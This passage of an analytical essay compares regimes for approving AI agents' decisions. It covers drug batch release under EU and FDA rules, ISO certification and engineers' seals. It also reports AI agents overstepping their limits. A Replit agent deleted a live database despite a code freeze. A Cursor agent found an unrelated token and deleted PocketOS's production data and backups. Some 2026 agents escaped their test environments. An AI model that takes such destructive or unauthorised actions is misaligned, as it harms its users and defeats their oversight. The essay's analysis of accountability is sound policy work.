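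The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Trained staff or outside firms may carry out another 21 tasks, which include most of the substantive checks, such as tracing the supply chain, auditing the factories, comparing test results with the specification, completing investigations and assessing changes to the process. The Qualified Person remains responsible for all this work and needs "on-going assurance" that the company's quality system is reliable.

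So even a Qualified Person relies mainly on other people's work when signing. They don't usually test any tablets, but they can ask about anything odd in the records and refuse to sign if the answers are poor. The rules on delegation mention only trained personnel and third parties, which seems to mean that a person must still be responsible for any check the company gives to software.

If something unexpected goes wrong in production, the Qualified Person may still certify the batch, but only if it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

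EU law requires each country to enforce a Qualified Person's duties, through either administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A country may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as it opens proceedings for a breach. Further penalties, including criminal ones, depend on national law. Because a Qualified Person signs a statement about each batch, an investigator can establish who was responsible for what much more easily than in a case against a British senior manager, who can answer an accusation by showing that they took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

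### The American quality unit

The United States gives the job to a department. FDA rules dating from 1978 require every drug maker to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Before the company releases a batch, the unit must review the batch's production records and make sure someone has investigated any unexplained discrepancy. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality.

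The unit's members need suitable education, training or experience, but no particular degree, and at a small company the unit may be one person. The consequences of a breach fall mostly on the company, whose products the FDA can ask a court to seize. But executives of drug makers can also be prosecuted for violations they could have prevented, under the same doctrine that applies to executives of device makers.

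### What counts as a signature on a computer

Much of this approval now happens on a screen. The rules that cover it are Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guidelines, last revised in 2011, and Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, which dates from 1997.

Under Annex 11, an electronic signature should have the same effect within the company as a handwritten one, stay permanently linked to its record, and include the date and time. A computer system that records batch release should let only Qualified Persons certify a batch and should identify who certified it.

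Part 11 requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as "review" or "approval". Each signature must belong to one individual. If it relies on a user name and password, the company must ensure that nobody can use a colleague's signature without help from at least one other person. The system must also keep an audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each record.

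A company would therefore defeat the purpose of both sets of rules if it gave an AI agent a Qualified Person's password so that the agent could certify batches overnight. The agent can prepare everything up to the signature, but a Qualified Person must sign.

Neither set of rules can establish that the signer read the record. Part 11 allows someone who signs several records in one sitting to enter only a password for each signature after the first. A reviewer who approved fifty records in a minute, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with denials, could still produce valid electronic signatures, although the time stamps would show an inspector how fast the reviewer had worked.

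European regulators are revising Annex 11 to strengthen its requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and oversight of suppliers, according to GMP Publishing. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that the draft revision drew about 2,900 comments.

### Europe's draft rules on AI

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, proposed the first annex to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines specifically about AI. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to machine-learning models in "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

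The draft covers only frozen models with deterministic output. Models that keep learning in use, or that may give different answers to the same input, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft applies the same wording to generative AI and large language models by name. In non-critical work, a company may use a language model if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for ensuring that its output suits the purpose.

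The American bank guidance, SR 26-2, does not cover generative AI (footnote 3), so a bank can still use it under whatever controls it chooses. A drug maker that did the same in critical work would be going against the draft's explicit advice and, if the draft became final, would have to defend the decision to an inspector. The GMP guidelines interpret binding law, so "should not" is close to a ban in practice. Neither text explains how to test a language model, so a company that wants to use one carefully gets little technical help.

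The draft seems to exclude language models because their output varies. But it excludes them by name, even if a company freezes a model and, with some effort, makes it give the same answer every time. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and a frozen model can make the same mistake on every tablet.

For the models the draft allows, an expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for describing the model's purpose and the inputs it will meet, including rare ones. Such an expert also defines the scores the model must reach, which should at least match the performance of the process it replaces. Someone must approve the description and the required scores before acceptance testing begins, but the draft doesn't specify who. The company must also keep the test data separate from the training data and check that the model bases its decisions on relevant features.

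Under two clauses, a company can test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a human operator and the company does more to show that the operator is reliable. The company should then write the operator's responsibility into the description of the model's use, monitor the operator's training and consistency, and keep records. In a critical process, somebody may have to review every output.

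Reviewers who check every output can still miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug maker that used AI to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal production. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked plausible. Months later, a periodic review found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile", even to some deviations that should have been high-risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before any new site can use the tool.

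### A rejected tablet and a batch on hold

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes 500,000 blood pressure tablets in a batch. A camera photographs each tablet, and a frozen vision model rejects the chipped ones. The model normally rejects about 2,000 tablets per batch, but it rejects 20,000 from this one. That exceeds the company's limit, so the batch fails this check and goes on hold.

An AI agent built on a language model then investigates. It reads the machine logs and earlier reports, concludes that a worn part in the tablet press caused the chips, and drafts a report. The machine has removed the damaged tablets, and samples of the remaining 480,000 meet the specification, so the agent recommends release.

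| Step | What the software does | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vision model goes into use | Sorts test tablets | The company approves the intended use, the required scores, the test plan and the results |
| Sorting | Accepts or rejects each tablet | Nobody |
| Opening the investigation | Proposes a risk rating | Quality staff approve the rating |
| Investigation | Drafts the cause and recommends release | Quality staff approve the report |
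| Batch record | Collects the documents | The responsible staff endorse them |
| Release | Nothing | The Qualified Person certifies the batch |

In an American factory, the quality unit would take the last decision.

The vision model fits the draft well. If human inspectors catch 95 of every 100 chipped tablets, the model must catch at least as many. The company must therefore know how well its inspectors do, and most companies have never measured this, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026). The model could mark doubtful tablets as "undecided" for a person to examine. If the company changed the tablets' colour, it would have to assess whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to.

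Under the draft, the company should not use a language model to recommend releasing a batch, because that recommendation bears so directly on product quality. Calling the agent's work non-critical because it only drafts and a person decides would make almost any use non-critical, as long as somebody signed at the end. Drapeau suggests a better approach, which separates finding and summarising similar past investigations from the very different task of working out the probable cause of a new problem, even if the same model does both.

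Suppose the agent has overlooked a humidity reading. The powder was too dry, which made the whole batch brittle. The tablets pass every test today but may crumble after six months in the packet. The quality reviewer reads a fluent report that explains the chips, and the Qualified Person reads a summary of that report. Either could catch the error, but both are reading the agent's account of the evidence. Annex 16 offers some protection because the risk assessment should consider whether to add the batch to the company's long-term stability tests, but someone who believes the chips came from a worn part has little reason to add it.

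A reviewer who read the raw logs before the agent's report would be more likely to notice the humidity. The company can afford this review. If the tablets sell for 10 cents each, the 480,000 are worth €48,000, and a full day of a Qualified Person's time, at perhaps €1,000, would be about 2% of that. Sign-off on each decision is practical here because one decision covers so many tablets, whereas each of Cigna's denials covered a single inexpensive claim.

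For now, people seem to make the final decision in practice too. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes systems in which AI recommends and humans decide as common in batch release.

### The company whose AI never mentioned validation

In October 2025 FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. They found insects and filth, and learned that the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The company had also used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

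The company had never carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields an acceptable product. It told the inspectors that it hadn't known of this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a separate passage on inappropriate use of AI. The FDA found that the company had failed to review what the AI wrote, which broke the existing rule that the quality unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications. The company had stopped making drugs by then, but if it resumes, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent that it uses for GMP work.

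The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that the earlier letters concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI*, calls this letter the first to cite inappropriate use of AI under the FDA's manufacturing rules.

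A company with insects in its factory would have been in trouble without any AI, so the case is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a careful manufacturer. A harder case would be a quality unit that signed the agent's documents after only a quick glance. Still, the FDA needed no new rule on AI to hold the company responsible, and its condition for future use explicitly mentions agents, whereas Europe's draft does not. The American position is also more permissive. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not read the letter as opposition to AI. Under the FDA's condition, the agent in the tablet example could recommend release as long as the quality unit reviewed and cleared the recommendation.

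### Banning a technology or judging each use

Europe's draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). Paris reports that many respondents objected to a categorical ban on technologies such as language models. They wanted the rules to depend on what a company uses a model for, how much harm an error could do, and what controls the company has in place.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, sounded open to this in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said the drafters had to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider their impact on products and patients.

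Drapeau adds that people are a highly variable component that drug makers have always managed. Companies train and monitor employees and make a named person accountable for important decisions, but they don't require an employee to give the same answer every day.

But his own analysis also shows why the drafters were wary. A company that rents a language model can't prove that its test cases were absent from the training data, and the model can be wrong without any sign of doubt. Misleading explanations and unannounced updates are as much a problem here as in banking. An employee can also be confidently wrong, but a manufacturer knows when it has replaced an employee and may not know when the model has changed.

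The fate of the ban matters more than Drapeau thinks. Drapeau gives it little weight because a qualified person will have to answer for the decision either way. But under a ban, the reviewer of a failed batch starts from the evidence. Without one, the reviewer may start from a machine's conclusion, and the experiments with radiologists and other doctors suggest that many would go along with it. Drapeau recognises this danger and proposes to qualify each reviewer for one system, one version of it and one task. The reviewer would have to spot planted errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A significant update to the model would require a reassessment. This would be expensive, but it would provide evidence that the person signing can catch the system's errors.

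The EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. The agency asked how well guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do) prevent invented data, how much human oversight they would still require, and what happens when a supplier controls them. It also asked whether some critical decisions should be off-limits regardless of the safeguards. Academics and other regulators were invited, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) has industry associations leading all six topics, including human oversight.

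The workshop didn't change the text, and the July 2025 exclusion remains the published position. In February the EMA expected to publish a final version of the annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending a final version to the Commission in the last quarter of that year, while EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

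## ISO certificates and the engineer's seal: two regimes not tied to one industry

Banks, airlines and drug makers have their own sign-off rules, but most businesses that might use an AI agent do not. Two older arrangements apply more widely. Certifiers check companies in almost any business against standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and American states license engineers to seal plans for projects such as bridges and factory boilers. Either arrangement could in principle cover an agent's decisions in any industry, but in practice both leave out most of those decisions.

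Suppose a company in Ohio makes steel racks for warehouses. Customers' computers send orders overnight, each with a floor plan and the weight of the pallets. An AI agent works out which beams each rack needs, draws the layout and releases the order for shipping. It misreads one customer's weights and chooses beams that can hold 5,000 pounds per level, when each level will carry 6,000.

### ISO 9001 and the name on the release record

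ISO 9001 sets requirements for quality management systems in any industry, and ISO 13485 does the same for medical device makers. Under the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, top managers must assign responsibilities and make sure staff understand them. Before releasing a product, the company must check that it meets the requirements, and it must keep a record of the evidence and of who authorised the release.

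The release record resembles a sign-off, but the company decides who may authorise a release and how closely that person must check it. The rack maker could adopt a procedure under which its operations manager authorises every order that passes the agent's own checks. Her name would be on the record for the overloaded rack, although she had never seen the order. An auditor might well accept this because the record identifies a person. A good auditor would also ask how the company knows that the agent's checks work.

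ISO published a new edition, ISO 9001:2026, on 16 September, according to *Training in 2027*, a guide from the training company Behaviour. DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* lists more emphasis on leaders' responsibility, including for ethical behaviour, and stronger requirements for managing changes to the quality system. The change requirements matter most to the rack maker, since replacing an order clerk with an agent is such a change. The core principles remain intact, according to *ISO 9001:2026* from ANSI, the American standards body. Companies certified to the 2015 edition have a transition period to move to the new one.

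### ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI

In December 2023, ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, which applies the same approach to AI. A company must set roles, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and plan how humans will oversee them. KPMG (2025), a consultancy that advises on the standard, also lists monitoring AI systems throughout their life.

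The standard covers simpler AI as well as language models and agents, which the American bank guidance and Europe's draft annex for drug makers exclude in different ways. The company selects the controls it needs from a list annexed to the standard and justifies leaving out the rest. The rack maker might decide to have an employee review 20 layouts a month. An auditor could challenge that plan if it ignored an obvious danger, but the standard sets no minimum number of reviews and does not require anyone to approve a layout before the racks ship.

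### Who signs the certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks these certification bodies. Auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then visit, interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, and an officer of that body usually signs it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

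The signer therefore vouches that an organisation had a working system when the auditors visited. The auditors' main job was to check whether the company could find and correct errors such as the overloaded rack. If they sampled 30 of the rack maker's 10,000 orders, they would probably miss that rack.

A scandal over breast implants shows that a manufacturer's quality system can look sound on paper even when its product is defective. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of the French company PIP, as European medical device law required, and visited eight times over about ten years. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone and hiding this from the auditors.

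Certifiers are new to auditing AI management systems. ISO (2025) did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, its extra requirements for bodies that do these audits, until July 2025, when several large technology companies already had certificates. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI credentials, names Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies certified since late 2024.

### How many companies have one, and what it is worth

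GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly count, gives 1,474,118 valid ISO 9001 certificates covering about 2.3 million sites. The 2023 figure was 837,978, but comparisons over time are unreliable because the count depends on which certification bodies take part each year, according to Mesopartner, a consultancy. The summary covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, and there seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates worldwide. They are probably still few compared with the number of companies using AI. In the European Union, 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001* from EVS, Estonia's standards body.

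The best argument for certification is that it produces evidence. If the overloaded rack collapsed, an investigator could look up who had set the agent's limits, who had tested it, and whether anyone had reported similar mistakes. A company without a management system might have none of this on file. The same records could help a British senior manager show that they took reasonable steps.

Certification also helps buyers. A warehouse operator that can't inspect its supplier's software can require a certificate in the contract and end the contract if the supplier loses its certification. Because the standards use the same terms across countries, a buyer in Ohio and a software supplier in Korea can agree on what an "impact assessment" should contain without writing their own definition.

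But nobody has to apply, and the companies with the worst controls have the least reason to. The applicant also pays the auditor and proposes the scope of the certificate, meaning the activities and sites it covers. The rack maker could certify its factory and leave out the online ordering system where the agent works. Its website could still display the certificate, and few customers would read the scope. A careful buyer can insist that the scope include the agent, but the warehouse workers under the rack can't, because they have no contract with the rack maker.

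### Responsible charge

The engineer's seal is much closer to a sign-off on a particular decision than an ISO certificate is. American states generally let engineers seal only work that was under their "responsible charge". The model law for state legislatures defines this as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers. NSPE adds that the engineer must be involved from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings isn't enough.

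In principle the seal could reach well beyond buildings. The model law's definition of engineering includes the design of "products, machines, processes, and systems" that could affect public safety, as quoted in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The same document contains a proposal to define the seal as a sign that the professional is in "responsible control" of the sealed document. Under the model rules it quotes, a digital signature must become invalid if any data in the document changes. That works well for a drawing, which changes only when somebody revises it, but it would work badly for an agent, because a supplier could update the agent without changing the sealed documents, and the signature would remain valid.

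If the warehouse's city requires sealed drawings for a tall-rack permit, the rack maker needs a licensed engineer to seal the agent's drawings. Her duties depend partly on where she works.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers may use it if they review its output and are already competent to do the work, and they are responsible for anything they seal. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate and wrote no new ones.

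North Carolina's licensing board expects more. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) requires the engineer to oversee all the data that goes into the AI, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the result without any AI program. This is a sensible test for the racks, because an engineer who added up the pallet weights herself would get 6,000 pounds and see that the beams were too weak. The test suits work that can be calculated independently. It would be nearly impossible to pass for a model that uses thousands of sensor readings to predict which machine will fail next, because no engineer could reach the same prediction by hand.

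NCEES adopted a national position in 2025 that licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility and must independently check AI output before using it. NCEES also urges state boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to Idaho's engineers in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that the state had not made it law.

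### The engineer who sealed too quickly

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considers a hypothetical engineer who used AI for two jobs after the mentor who used to check the engineer's work retired. The engineer checked a report on groundwater pollution thoroughly against journal articles but gave only a cursory look to a set of plans for groundwater equipment. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

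The board found nothing wrong with using AI to draft either document. It faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private data without permission and for leaving technical citations out of the report. Sealing the plans was a worse failure because the engineer had not been in responsible charge of them. The board compared the software to an intern, whose supervisor sets guidelines and constraints for the work, questions the result, and accepts it only after understanding it.

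The board was less consistent about disclosure. Its discussion described AI's contribution as large enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that the engineer had no general duty to do so unless the contract required it. Engineers who want a clear rule will have to look to their contracts or their state board.

The comparison with an intern also has limits. An intern might produce two layouts a week, but the rack maker's agent might produce 40 a night. Checking them at half an hour each would take 20 hours, more than two engineers could do in a working day. On NSPE's strict definition, even a careful check wouldn't put the engineer in responsible charge, because the agent had started and finished each design before she saw it. She could come closer by setting the agent's rules in advance, such as which beams it may use, what safety margin it must leave and which orders it must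 send to her unfinished. It is unclear whether a board would accept that as involvement "from conception to completion". The Texas opinion, which emphasizes reviewing output, seems easier to satisfy.

### Why most engineers never need a seal

If the city didn't ask for sealed drawings, probably nobody at the rack maker would need a licence. Most states let companies employ unlicensed engineers to design their products, a rule engineers call the industrial exemption. According to NSPE, 53 American states and territories have licensing exemptions to varying degrees. The industrial exemption would cover the people who designed the beams and the people who set up the agent.

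*Industrial Exemption* (2014), from the public affairs arm of the engineering society ASME, defended the exemption. It argued that a properly insured company with good procedures has enough at stake to protect the public, and that requiring licences in several states burdens engineers without making anyone safer. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* argues instead that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to safety that overrides all others. NSPE's members would gain work if more jobs required a licence, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A licensed engineer has a reason to refuse an unsafe order from the boss, because obeying it could mean losing the licence.

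Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX poses a problem for both sides. Neither the company's insurance and procedures nor the employees who acted for the regulator prevented the crashes. A duty to the public helps only if the engineer can act on it without being punished.

### The exam that 81 people took

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. At first, experienced people could qualify without a software engineering exam. Texas ended that route in 2006, after which candidates had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) recounts how NSPE, the Texas board and two groups from the electrical engineers' society IEEE worked with NCEES on an exam in software engineering, which began in 2013.

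NCEES counted only 81 candidates for the exam over five sittings and dropped it after April 2019. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession.

Critics had predicted much of this. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the unanimous conclusions of an Association for Computing Machinery task force. They objected that candidates would have to study chemistry and fluid mechanics for a general engineering exam, that multiple-choice questions couldn't test the skill of building safe software, and that exams would always lag behind the technology. They also found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software. Above all, they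 pointed out that the industrial exemption would excuse almost everyone who wrote such software, because nearly all worked for companies or the government.

A better-designed exam might resolve some of these objections. The exemption is a more basic problem, because an exam is of little use if people may do the same work without passing it.

Knight and Leveson also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to recognise malpractice by software engineers, partly because software engineering wasn't a licensed profession. Licensing could therefore expose engineers to malpractice claims and expensive insurance, and over time juries and insurers might decide what counted as good practice. But people injured by bad software might benefit from being able to sue the engineer who approved it.

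In Texas, licensing brought neither the benefits its supporters hoped for nor the harm its opponents feared. Two professors who had opposed it reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had "practically no effect" after four years and that no student had asked them about it.

The computer scientist David Parnas (2021) argues in *Software Engineering* that licensing won't work until the law requires licensed people for certain kinds of software, as it does for rewiring a house. He would also test lasting capabilities rather than try to list everything a software engineer should know, since much of that goes out of date within a few years. He cites the two 737 MAX crashes as evidence that licensing is needed, but they are weaker evidence than he suggests, because the software did what Boeing had specified. A licensing exam for programmers would have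 helped only if it also taught them to question the specification.

Parnas is right that demand has to come first, and AI makes it harder to decide whom to license. If an agent writes the code for the rack maker's ordering system, the person who most needs to be competent may be the one who decides what the agent is allowed to do. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) partly addresses this by recommending licensure standards for people who "design, develop, or oversee" AI that directly affects public safety. It also calls for software upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the first launch.

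Under rules NCEES proposed in June, a discontinued exam could return only if at least ten state boards showed a need for it, a national professional society supported it, and at least one accredited degree programme existed in the subject. A revived software exam could meet all these conditions and still attract few candidates, because the rack maker could go on hiring people who hadn't taken it.

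## Where AI agents fall outside every sign-off regime

The regimes described so far differ in what brings software under them, who signs, what the signature covers and which later changes need a new signature.

| Regime | What brings software under it | Who signs | What the signature covers | What needs a new signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank model guidance | Being a complex statistical, economic or financial model, but not generative or agentic AI | Whoever the bank chooses | The model | Nothing automatically |
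| UK Senior Managers Regime | Use by a regulated financial firm | A regulator approves the manager, but nobody has to sign for the software | The manager's fitness for the role | A new senior manager |
| US medical devices | The maker's intended use, unless a clinician can check the reasons for the advice | An FDA official, if the device needs clearance | The device | A significant change outside the approved plan |
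| Utah's prescription pilot | The state's agreement with the company | A doctor at first, later nobody in advance | Each renewal | Not specified |
| Insurance denials in California | Use in judging medical necessity | A doctor or other licensed professional | Each denial | Every new denial |
| Aircraft | Being part of the aircraft's design | Engineers and officials, then the captain and dispatcher | The design, then the flight | A design change, and every new flight |
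| EU medicines | Use in making or testing medicines | The Qualified Person | Each batch | Every new batch |
| ISO certificates | The company's choice | An officer of the certification body | The management system | Renewal, usually after three years |
| Engineer's seal | Use in preparing a document that needs a seal | The engineer in responsible charge | The document | Any revision |

Most of these rules each apply to a single industry. A company outside those industries usually encounters only the last two, and it needs an ISO certificate only if it or its customers want one.

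### One agent's working day

Suppose a company in Massachusetts sells gloves, dressings and glucose test strips to clinics and to patients at home. It makes nothing itself, gives clinics 60 days to pay and has no ISO certificate. Its AI agent runs on a rented language model and has access to the stock system, the website's code, the customer chat, the accounts and email.

An AI agent calculates that a company will run out of gloves within days and orders 2,000 boxes for $16,000. No sign-off regime covers the order, so nobody is required to approve it. The company may have its own rule that a manager must approve large orders, but it can change that rule at any time.

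At 9:15 the agent fixes a bug in the website's live code. Again, nobody has to sign off. American companies can generally employ unlicensed software engineers, so the law doesn't require a licensed person to check the agent's work. If the agent had changed the code of an insulin calculator, the maker would have had to review and approve the change.

At 11:30 a man with diabetes asks in the chat whether he can leave a dressing on his foot ulcer for a week. The agent says yes, because the leaflet gives seven days as the maximum, but doesn't ask whether the wound is infected. The FDA treats software as a device if its maker intends it to give patients this kind of advice, but the company uses the agent for customer service and makes no medical claims for it. So probably nobody has to sign off here either, although the FDA could disagree.

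A clinic places an order that would take it over its $20,000 credit limit. The seller's AI agent raises the limit to $50,000 and ships the goods. The bank guidance doesn't apply because the seller isn't a bank, and no one has to sign off. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers business credit as well as consumer loans, still forbids the seller to discriminate.

At 4:30 the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent by email. They agree on a year's supply of test strips at $9 a box, with a minimum of 1,000 boxes a month. The company sells about 600 a month. Nobody at either company has read the emails, and nobody is required to sign off on the deal.

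By evening the agent has committed the company to $124,000 of purchases. About $43,000 of that is for test strips the company has no customers for, and the strips will expire. The company could have required an employee to approve all five actions, but an employee with hundreds of such approvals a day would soon be signing off without reviewing them, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

### Software that the rules leave out

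Some texts exclude agents or language models by name. Footnote 3 of the American bank guidance does this and leaves a gap in the rules, whereas Europe's draft Annex 22 would bar language models from critical work. The OCC (2026) partly fills the American gap in its November framework for examiners, but it only suggests that a bank's controls "could increase" with the harm an agent might do.

Other rules depend on the purpose the maker claims. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, the answer about the foot ulcer would fall under device law if the company advertised its agent as a wound adviser. If half the agent's chats were about wounds, the company would struggle to call it an ordering tool, but nobody has to estimate that share before the agent is launched.

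In most companies, purchasing and programming fall outside the regimes, although an agent can do a lot of damage in both. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but it was evidently only an instruction, and the agent could still make changes. A rule requiring a person to approve each deletion would have helped only if the software had enforced it.

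### Approvals that no longer match the system

Suppose the medical-supplies company had been more careful. In March a manager tries the agent on 200 typical customer questions, finds the answers good and signs a form approving it. In June the supplier replaces the language model. The signed form is still on file, but nobody at the company has tested the agent with the new model.

When a bank buys a model, the guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accepts that the supplier may not hand over its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the model, validate it and keep checking its results. This is workable for a credit scorecard that changes once a year, but much harder for a language model that changes every few months. The guidance also doesn't apply to language models. The OCC suggests reassessing a system after it changes, but a bank can do so only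 if it learns of the change.

A company can also build a dangerous system from parts that all seem acceptable. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had such a system. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

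The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software where developers can test changes safely. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting some stored data. In an unrelated file it found a token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and used it to send the deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. But the storage belonged to the live database. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the backups were stored so close to the main database that they were deleted too.

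Most of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had consulted lawyers and had an interest in blaming his suppliers. Crane also published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed and broken its rules, but this is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model will produce a plausible apology whether or not it is accurate. Still, the sequence of events shows why approving each part separately may not be enough, because someone checking the model might not have known about the token, and someone checking the token might not have expected an agent to find it.

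Aviation regulators deal with this problem by approving the whole aircraft as well as its parts. American bank regulators take a milder approach. In the April guidance, the Federal Reserve and other agencies call it sound practice to assess the combined risk of a bank's models, including how they interact and depend on each other. But the guidance doesn't cover an agent that connects those models.

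### Customers' agents, and agents still under test

The regimes mostly regulate the firm that sells a product or provides a service, but its customers now have agents too. OpenAI has added a checkout to ChatGPT, and Amazon has a "Buy For Me" feature that purchases goods from other shops, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Visa and OpenAI have announced plans to build personal agents that can make purchases.

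A clinic's agent might order $30,000 of dressings from the medical-supplies company. The company can't test that agent or see its instructions, and nobody has to approve the agent before it starts spending the clinic's money. The company can only check that the clinic authorised the purchase. Technical protocols under development would let an agent present proof of what it may buy and how much it may spend. Banks face the same problem with outside agents that use their channels. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework mentions these agents only as something a bank's resilience plans may address.

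Testing is another gap, because most sign-offs come just before a product goes into use. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Approval before release would have come too late if the agents were still being tested.

Older regimes avoid this mistake where a test is obviously dangerous. An aircraft maker needs a special FAA certificate before it flies a prototype, and a company generally needs the FDA's permission to try a high-risk medical device on patients. Testing software seems harmless by comparison as long as the test environment is sealed off, but no regime in the table requires anyone to confirm that it is before a developer tests an agent.

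Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by several US senators to hold both the developers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

### Who is liable when nobody signed

The law still applies to agents, and some of the regimes in the table cover them. For example, a British bank's senior managers answer for its savings agent, and California's law on insurance denials applies to any software. Where no regime requires a signature, a court can still enforce a contract that an agent made, or order a company to pay for the harm its agent caused.

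The medical-supplies company probably can't get out of the test-strip contract on the grounds that nobody read it. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. This rule comes from the same uniform act as Michigan's definition of an electronic agent. It doesn't turn every exchange of emails between two programs into a contract, since ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

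Proskauer points out that the uniform act applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically. The act also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software. A patient who types 100 boxes instead of 10 may be able to cancel the order if the website gave no chance to correct the mistake, and a seller can't remove this right in its terms of service. The company can't use this rule against its supplier, because no person was involved on either side.

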